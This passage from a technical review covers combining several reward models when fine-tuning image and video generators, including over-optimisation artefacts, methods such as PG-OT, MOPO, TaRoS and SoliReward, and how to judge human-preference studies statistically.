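Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show that rewards can begin to conflict only later in training. They trained an image generator on CLIP alone and tracked three other rewards. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and the two human-preference scores, HPS and HP, had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%. A generator far from the Pareto front can improve one quality without harming the others, but near the front, improving one means worsening another.

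The front's position also depends on the prompt, since even a perfect image of an empty beach may score lower than an ordinary portrait. Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on losses of the form $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, which use one constant target $C$ for all prompts. In this form, the constant doesn't affect training, because its gradient is zero. But the loss does reward higher scores without limit, even after an image has reached the best score its prompt allows, so their practical point still holds.

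PG-OT sets a limit for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the images on the Pareto front become the targets. During training, PG-OT matches new images that every target dominates to the targets by optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of each pair is the squared distance between the two images' reward scores.

Suppose two new images score (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) on two rewards, and the front contains (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6). The squared distance from the first image to the first target is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and to the second target it is 0.16. For the second image, the distances are swapped, so each image moves towards the target that most raises its higher score. Because the plan has to use both targets, the generator can't push every image towards the same one.

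This first stage uses four rewards, and an AI judge removes any reward that starts to produce hacked images. Training then continues on the more reliable rewards, ICT and HP, with targets from the generator's latest images. The table shows the results in per cent, compared with the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. "Better on all four" is the share of images that improved on every reward.

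| Training | ICT | HP | CLIP | HPS | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.5 | 90.3 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3) | 50.8 | 56.4 | 46.5 | 86.0 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 50.6 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 81.9 | 11.2 | 3.7 |
| PG-OT | 56.4 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 61.7 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

The weighted sum mainly raised HPS, one of the two less reliable rewards. PG-OT has the largest share of images that improve on every reward, but five in six images fail to improve on at least one, and its CLIP win rate is below 50%. The comparison is uneven because the sums kept the two less reliable rewards throughout. A sum of ICT and HP alone would have shown how much the transport method adds.

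People preferred PG-OT's images to the original generator's 76% of the time, to those from training on a weighted sum of four rewards 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. The closest result therefore came from training on a single reliable reward, and training on the weighted sum does not seem to have improved on the original generator.

### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

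None of these methods guarantees that a particular quality won't fall. A constraint addresses this directly. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, maximise one objective while keeping the others above a minimum. Their method, MOPO, solves

$$\max_\pi\; p(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_k(\pi) \ge b_k$$

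Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $p$ is the probability that its outputs beat those of a comparison model on the main objective, and $q_k$ is the same probability for secondary objective $k$. A developer of a video generator could maximise text alignment and require $q \ge 0.5$ for motion, so that motion is on average no worse than before.

In the solution, each output's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp\big((p + \sum_k \lambda_k q_k)/\tau\big)$, with $p$ and $q_k$ now measured for that output. This is again a weighted sum, but the method finds the weights $\lambda_k$ automatically. If motion falls below its minimum, its weight rises until the requirement is met, and the weight can drop to zero when motion is well above the minimum. The developer sets the minimums and doesn't have to guess which weights will achieve them.

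The paper illustrates this with a toy problem in which the model picks a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward depends on $\sqrt{y} - y$ and is highest at $y = 0.25$, and the other depends on $-y^2$ and is highest at 0. Every value from 0 to 0.25 is therefore on the Pareto front. The requirement $-y^2 \ge -0.01$ gives $y = 0.1$ directly. A weighted sum could also reach that point, but someone would have to try different weights to find it.

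The estimate of $q_k$ comes from limited data, so a requirement can appear to be met when it isn't. MOPO therefore applies the minimum to a pessimistic estimate. Developers also rarely know what minimum is achievable, so the practical version sets it to a fraction of what the model recently achieved. This minimum falls when the model's results get worse, so small losses could add up. The requirement also covers only the average, so some videos can still have terrible motion if others make up for it.

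Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on language models, not image generators. With three objectives, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. DPO on pairs where the objectives agreed scored 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11, and a method based on weighted sums scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08. Another method, PARM, scored higher than MOPO on harmlessness, at 0.23.

A simpler way to put a hard reward first is to count the easy one only for outputs that reach a threshold on the hard one. Liu, Dong and colleagues do this because they found that when one reward is much easier than another, a language model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. For the woman with the cup, motion quality would count only if the video showed all three actions. The threshold has to be low enough for some videos to reach it. If all four videos in a group miss it, their motion rewards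 are all zero and the generator learns nothing about motion from that prompt.

### When to use weights, constraints or pair filtering

Weighting the rewards is the sensible default if they are reliable and mostly rise together. In both CaPO and Flow-DPO with a constant penalty, adding rewards did little harm on ordinary prompts. The developer should first put the rewards on a common scale, and should track each dimension separately because the total can rise while text alignment collapses. Weighting is also the natural choice if users set the balance themselves, as in Flow-NRG.

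A constraint makes more sense if one quality must not get worse, such as text alignment in a product for illustrating exact instructions. The minimum is best defined relative to the original generator, for example as winning at least half of the comparisons with it on motion. An absolute minimum, such as a motion score of 2, has no clear meaning because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. For image and video generators, this advice rests mostly on theory because MOPO's evidence comes from text.

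Filtering by dominance is useful when nobody can say how much motion is worth a given loss of text alignment, because it needs neither weights nor a common scale. It suits DPO, where a developer can generate many candidates in advance and discard most of them. It works less well with GRPO because a group of four videos may contain no pair in which one dominates the other, especially with eight dimensions. Filtering also discards some of the most useful examples for difficult prompts.

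A developer can combine the approaches by discarding only the pairs in which the winner follows the prompt less closely than the loser, then using a weighted sum to choose among the rest. This protects text alignment and keeps good pairs in which the winner is only slightly worse on composition.

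## Detecting over-optimisation and judging the trained generator

Weights, constraints and filters all rely on higher scores meaning better outputs. Training makes this less reliable, because a generator that learns to score well also learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

Suppose a reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1 across the outputs for a prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of four outputs then raises the reward by 1.46 on average, but half of that gain is error, and true quality rises by only 0.73. A second reward model with unrelated errors would show a gain of about 0.73 rather than 1.46. Picking is limited to outputs the generator already makes, but training can shift the generator towards outputs with much larger errors, so quality can fall while the reward keeps rising.

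### What over-optimised images look like

The visible faults of over-optimisation depend on the reward. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), rewards for beauty or human preference lead to oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt lead to deformed objects.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked eight measures during training. Training on an object detector raised the detector's score but lowered aesthetics and predicted preference. Training on HPSv2 did the reverse, and the measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. The table shows how GPT-4o scored the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on a separate benchmark. ArtifactReward, described below, is the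 team's remedy.

| Training of Janus-Pro-7B | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPSv2 + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training with HPSv2 alone made the images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful. Adding the detector as a second reward improved all three scores. The smaller version of Janus-Pro improved on all three with HPSv2 alone, perhaps because it started much lower and had more room to improve before the reward's errors mattered.

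Even so, duplicated limbs, warped objects and merged bodies appeared under every reward, including the combination. Hong and colleagues explain this with a test of 202 image pairs, each containing one image with such a fault and one without. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in only 53% of pairs, and the detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Adding the two rewards together doesn't help with faults that neither detects.

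Over-optimisation can also make outputs more alike. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes generators that drop the background when GenEval, an object test, is the only reward. With preference rewards, they converge on a few styles and colours. Each image may look fine by itself, so a developer has to compare many images for the same prompt to notice the similarity. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) uses 64 images per prompt to measure diversity and drift from the original generator.

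### When one dimension drives the total

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B on VideoReward's three scores. They compared fixed weights on the scores with TaRoS, their method for changing those weights during training. The last column is an aesthetic score that neither version used as a reward.

| Training of Wan2.1-1.3B | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | LAION aesthetics |
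|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
| Fixed weights | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

With fixed weights, the sum of the three scores rises by 0.72, almost entirely because of text alignment, while visual quality falls by 0.04. Someone tracking only the total would miss this drop, though it is small and the LAION score rises slightly. The VBench results are less favourable, with image quality falling from 67.7 to 66.6 and aesthetic quality from 60.9 to 59.0 after fixed-weight training with VideoReward.

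The team's second concern is saturation, when a reward gives nearly the same score to every video in a group. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation then magnifies noise. TaRoS measures how well a reward separates a group of $G$ videos with the Hoyer index:

$$S = \frac{\sqrt{G} - \|r\|_1/\|r\|_2}{\sqrt{G} - 1}$$

Here $\|r\|_1$ is the sum of the rewards, assuming none is negative, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal rewards give an index of 0. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.46, while 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.004. TaRoS gives a reward more weight if its index is higher than the next reward's in a fixed order, which starts with visual quality.

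The weight also rises with the group's average score on that reward. This partly works against the purpose of the method, because a reward the generator has mastered has a high average. The index depends on the level of the scores as well as their spread, so rewards of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 have the same gaps as the last example but an index more than twenty times as high.

TaRoS still scored higher than fixed weights on VBench, with a total of 79.84 against 79.46 when VideoReward supplied the rewards. The untrained generator scored 79.58, so training with fixed weights slightly lowered its score. Using the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge raised the totals to 80.56 for TaRoS and 79.72 for fixed weights, and it delayed saturation but didn't prevent it.

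Li and colleagues also argue that the larger judge is less biased towards particular subjects. On real videos of comparable quality, its scores had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 3.4, compared with up to 55.84 for VideoReward. But a judge that gave every video the same score would have a coefficient of zero, so low variation could also mean the judge barely distinguishes between videos.

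### Penalties and extra rewards as brakes

A KL penalty for moving away from the original model slows the rise of the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that the penalty mainly delays over-optimisation. Judged by eye, images from runs with and without the penalty had similar faults when the runs reached similar rewards. Comparing runs at similar rewards is the right approach, since at a fixed number of training steps a penalty can look effective simply because the generator has learned less.

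In *GARDO* (2025), adding a KL penalty to an existing method, DiffusionNFT, reduced the damage to measures outside training. But after 400 steps the generator had reached only 0.72 on GenEval, the training reward, and it might have shown the same faults later. Better-designed methods may do more than delay these faults. *GARDO*'s own method learned faster than the version with the plain penalty and raised an aesthetic score that it didn't train on. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) adapts the penalty during training and reports fewer blank white backgrounds with the reward still high. *Distribution-Based Regularization* compares all its models at the same reward, such as 0.95 or 0.96 on GenEval, so that a model doesn't look better just because it learned more slowly.

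Adding rewards delayed the failure in *Explicit Critic Guidance* too. When the generator trained on HPS as well as GenEval, it kept the requested objects and produced fuller scenes, but it could still come to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough. The paper therefore recommends stopping early. Ba and colleagues rightly object that early stopping leaves the causes in place, but a developer with an imperfect reward still has to decide when to stop training.

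Training on several rewards together can also lower individual scores. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval when trained on that reward alone, and 0.924 when trained on CLIP, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together. Its HPSv2.1 score was 0.364 with HPSv2.1 alone and 0.313 with the combination. All these runs lasted 300 iterations, but the combined run took only a third of its prompts from each task, so less training on each reward may explain part of the gap.

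Developers can also add a reward that targets a fault they have already found. For ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of a question about unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no". ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPSv2 raised Janus-Pro-7B's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, but the generator's consistency with the prompt stayed slightly below its level before this training.

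*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses two kinds of check. One looks for faults visible in a single image, such as garbled text that nobody requested. The other compares the new image with one the frozen original generator made for the same prompt, which can reveal gradual drift that isn't visible in a single image. Both kinds cover only the faults that their designers anticipated.

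### SoliReward: pass or fail, and no spikes

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to make the reward model harder to exploit. Their annotators judge one video at a time and mark it "pass" or "fail" on a single quality, such as whether bodies are deformed. In a trial with five annotators, raw agreement was 77% on this task and 55% when they compared two videos. Most of that gap arises because pass or fail has fewer options, so annotators agree more often by chance. The published kappa values imply chance agreement of about 55% on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. Agreement is still higher on pass or fail after correction for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.35.

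SoliReward trains on pairs of one passing and one failing video, which can have different prompts. Plain Bradley-Terry training only requires passing videos to score above failing ones, so the reward model can score one passing video far above another because of some irrelevant feature. A generator will then learn to produce that feature. To pull the scores of passing videos together, SoliReward also trains on pairs of them as ties, with PickScore's target of one half. It doesn't treat pairs of failing videos as ties, because one may be much worse than the other.

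Here is an invented group of four videos, of which the first fails and the others pass:

| Scores | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2.5, 6 | −1.21, −0.29, −0.06, +1.56 |
| 0, 3.8, 4, 4.2 | −1.73, +0.46, +0.58, +0.69 |

Training on the first set of scores pushes the generator towards one video and slightly away from two acceptable ones, while training on the second mainly pushes it away from the failure. But once every video in a group passes, the second way of scoring gives them almost equal scores by design, which brings back the saturation problem.

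Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo with both versions of the reward model. Including the tied pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it raised the generator's human-fidelity score on VBench-2.0 from 0.869 to 0.900. In another test, adding a loss that treats scoring as pass-or-fail classification left accuracy at about 78% but lowered the human-fidelity score to 0.883. In both tests the more accurate reward model produced the higher-scoring generator, but the accuracy gap was less than a point, so accuracy was a poor guide to how much the generators would differ.

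The generator trained with SoliReward scored 0.33 on VideoReward's motion dimension, while the one trained directly on that dimension scored only 0.16. This is hard to explain, because training on a reward should normally raise that reward most. The VideoReward run may not have trained well, so the comparison probably exaggerates SoliReward's advantage.

### Six rewards in LingBot-Video

Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, describe LingBot-Video, a July 2026 generator intended partly for robotics. They trained it with GRPO on six separate rewards:

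| Reward | How it works | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | HPSv3 scores the frames | Blur and artefacts |
| Text alignment | Qwen3.6-27B answers questions about short time windows | Missing actions |
| Dynamic degree | Qwen3.6-27B rates movement from 1 to 5 | Static videos |
| Motion coherence | A model estimates the real speed of the movement | Artificial slow motion |
| Human motion | A fine-tuned model looks for bodily errors | Extra limbs, distorted faces |
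| Physical plausibility | An evaluator compares the frames with what the caption leads it to expect | Vanishing objects, unfinished tasks |

Several of these prevent the generator from exploiting a weakness in another. A frozen video might score well on visual quality but would lose points for dynamic degree. The physical reward also measures whether the task was completed, so the generator can't avoid physical errors by leaving out the event.

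LingBot-Video normalises each reward within its group before taking the weighted sum, so a saturated reward can contribute as much as an informative one. It uses no KL penalty at this stage, but it does avoid one known cause of over-optimisation. GRPO adds random noise to explore different outputs, and according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, some samplers leave part of this noise in the picture, where a reward model may score it as fine texture. LingBot-Video's sampler keeps the total noise at the right level for the generator.

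A later stage uses no reward model. It trains on pairs in which a real clip is always preferred to a video the generator made for the same prompt. The generator can't exploit a scorer's errors, but even an excellent generated video is marked as worse. Training can therefore teach the generator to copy irrelevant features of the real clips, such as their typical camera work. This stage does include a penalty for moving away from the original model.

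The team shows examples from before and after this training, but its human study compares LingBot-Video only with other companies' generators. The study therefore can't show how much the six rewards contributed.

### Checking a training run

A developer can find most of these failures with a few routine checks:

1. **Keep back a reward model.** It should have a different base network and different training data from the ones used in training, so that it is less likely to share their errors. *Distribution-Based Regularization* applies a similar rule and doesn't count measures whose image encoder is the same as the reward's, or closely related to it.
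2. **Track every dimension at every checkpoint.** The prompts and random seeds should stay the same. The developer should also measure movement, to catch motion collapse, as well as diversity within each prompt and how often a reward gives a whole group nearly equal scores.
3. **Stop when the measures separate.** If the training reward still rises while the held-back model's score falls over several checkpoints, the earlier checkpoint is probably better. Choosing the best of many checkpoints inflates the held-back score a little, so the final result needs another test.
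4. **Ask people.** They should compare the chosen checkpoint with the original generator, without knowing which is which, and judge each dimension separately.

Developers should compare training methods at similar levels of reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared its generator with one trained using Flow-GRPO. The two had similar benchmark scores, but when PickScore was the reward, the paper's generator won 70% of the comparisons on image quality.

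### Gains measured by the training reward

A win rate from the reward model used in training mostly shows that the optimisation worked. If the generator learned to exploit an error, the same model will make that error again when it judges the result. Several published gains depend at least partly on such scores:

| Method | Result on a training reward | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-DPO, constant penalty | Wins 68–91% of comparisons by VideoReward | VBench up 0.22 points; a human comparison agreed |
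| MPO on CogVideoX-5B | VisionReward total up 0.270 | Human comparisons on the smaller CogVideoX-2B |
| CaPO on SDXL | MPS, VQAScore and aesthetics up | GenEval up from 0.55 to 0.59 |
| TaRoS with VideoReward | All three VideoReward scores up | VBench up 0.26 points |
| SoliReward | Its own score up from 4.56 to 5.36 | VBench-2.0 human fidelity up from 0.843 to 0.900 |

The main result tables in *Explicit Critic Guidance* also use the training rewards, so they measure how efficiently the method raises a reward but not how much the images improved. The gains on outside measures in the last column are mostly much smaller than the headline gains, as one would expect if part of each headline gain is error.

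### The good-same-bad protocol

In a good-same-bad comparison, a rater sees two videos for the same prompt side by side and judges whether the first is better, about the same or worse. The rater isn't told which generator made which video, and the order is random. The "same" option keeps raters from having to guess when the difference is slight. For LingBot-Video, Ma and colleagues used 400 prompts for each comparison with another generator.

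Suppose raters compare 100 pairs on motion quality and judge the trained generator better in 40, the same in 35 and worse in 25. With $G$, $S$ and $B$ for these counts, there are several ways to summarise the result:

| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net preference | $(G-B)/(G+S+B)$ | +15% |
| Win rate, ties count half | $(G+S/2)/(G+S+B)$ | 57.5% |
| Win rate without ties | $G/(G+B)$ | 61.5% |
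| Ratio | $(G+S)/(B+S)$ | 1.25, or "25% better" |

A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*, report that training on four rewards improved their generator's overall good-same-bad result by 31%, but give neither the formula nor the number of videos. If 31% is a net preference, the win rate with half-counted ties is 65.5%. If it comes from the ratio and 35% of the pairs were ties, the net preference is 18%.

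Asking about each dimension separately is more informative than asking for one overall verdict. Xue and colleagues found large gains in visual and motion quality but only a modest gain in text alignment, which they attribute to an inaccurate text-alignment reward. A developer can respond by improving that reward.

The choice of baseline also determines what a study can show. For TaRoS, 65 raters each judged 20 pairs. On motion quality, they preferred the trained generator in 47.6% of judgements and the untrained one in 18.9%. This is good evidence that training helped, but not that changing the weights helped, because the raters didn't compare TaRoS with a version trained with fixed weights. If everyone saw the same 20 pairs, the 1,300 judgements also cover at most 20 prompts.

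*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares three generators trained on PickScore with one another, but not with the original generator. Eight evaluators, who didn't know which method had made each image, preferred the paper's own method 51.4% of the time and the other two 29.4% and 19.2% of the time. The paper presents this as a sign that the reward gains are not merely over-optimisation. But without a comparison to the original, the preferred generator could simply be the least damaged of the three.

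### What 50 videos can show

In *Stream-R1*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a fast video generator to imitate a slower one, giving more weight to samples that a reward model scored highly for visual quality, motion and text alignment. Five annotators compared it with an earlier method, Reward Forcing, on 50 one-minute videos. The win rates count each tie as half a win. The last column adds approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts.

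| Dimension | Win | Tie | Lose | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency | 25 | 1 | 24 | 51.0% | 37–65% |
| Plausible motion | 30 | 3 | 17 | 63.0% | 50–76% |
| Visual quality | 29 | 2 | 19 | 60.0% | 47–73% |
| Text alignment | 22 | 9 | 18 | 54.1% | 41–67% |
| Overall | 28 | 1 | 21 | 57.0% | 43–71% |

The text-alignment row adds up to 49, so one verdict is missing. The other rows add up to 50, which means each video contributes one verdict despite the five annotators. Having several people judge a video makes its verdict more reliable but doesn't increase the number of videos.

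Wu and colleagues conclude that people prefer Stream-R1 on all five dimensions. The counts favour it on each, but by only one video for temporal consistency. Only the motion result, 30 to 17, comes close to being statistically convincing. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, and testing five dimensions raises the chance of finding one. If the true overall win rate is 57%, a study needs about 400 videos to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. With 50 videos, the true rate would have to be about 70% to give the same chance.

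Motion scores from an AI judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, conflicted with the annotators' judgements. Stream-R1 scored 4.04 out of 5 and Reward Forcing scored 4.18. The questions may have differed, since people judged whether the motion was reasonable, while the AI judge rated its dynamics, which could partly reflect the amount of movement. A developer who relied on the AI judge alone would have concluded that motion got slightly worse.

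To keep the three dimensions improving together, Stream-R1 also subtracts the spread of their recent gains from the reward. But at any step, this spread is the same for every video, so subtracting it reduces all the sample weights by the same factor and can't favour videos that are good on the lagging dimension. A separate part of the method does direct more attention to weak dimensions within each video. Adding the balancing scheme left the VBench total unchanged at 83.67.
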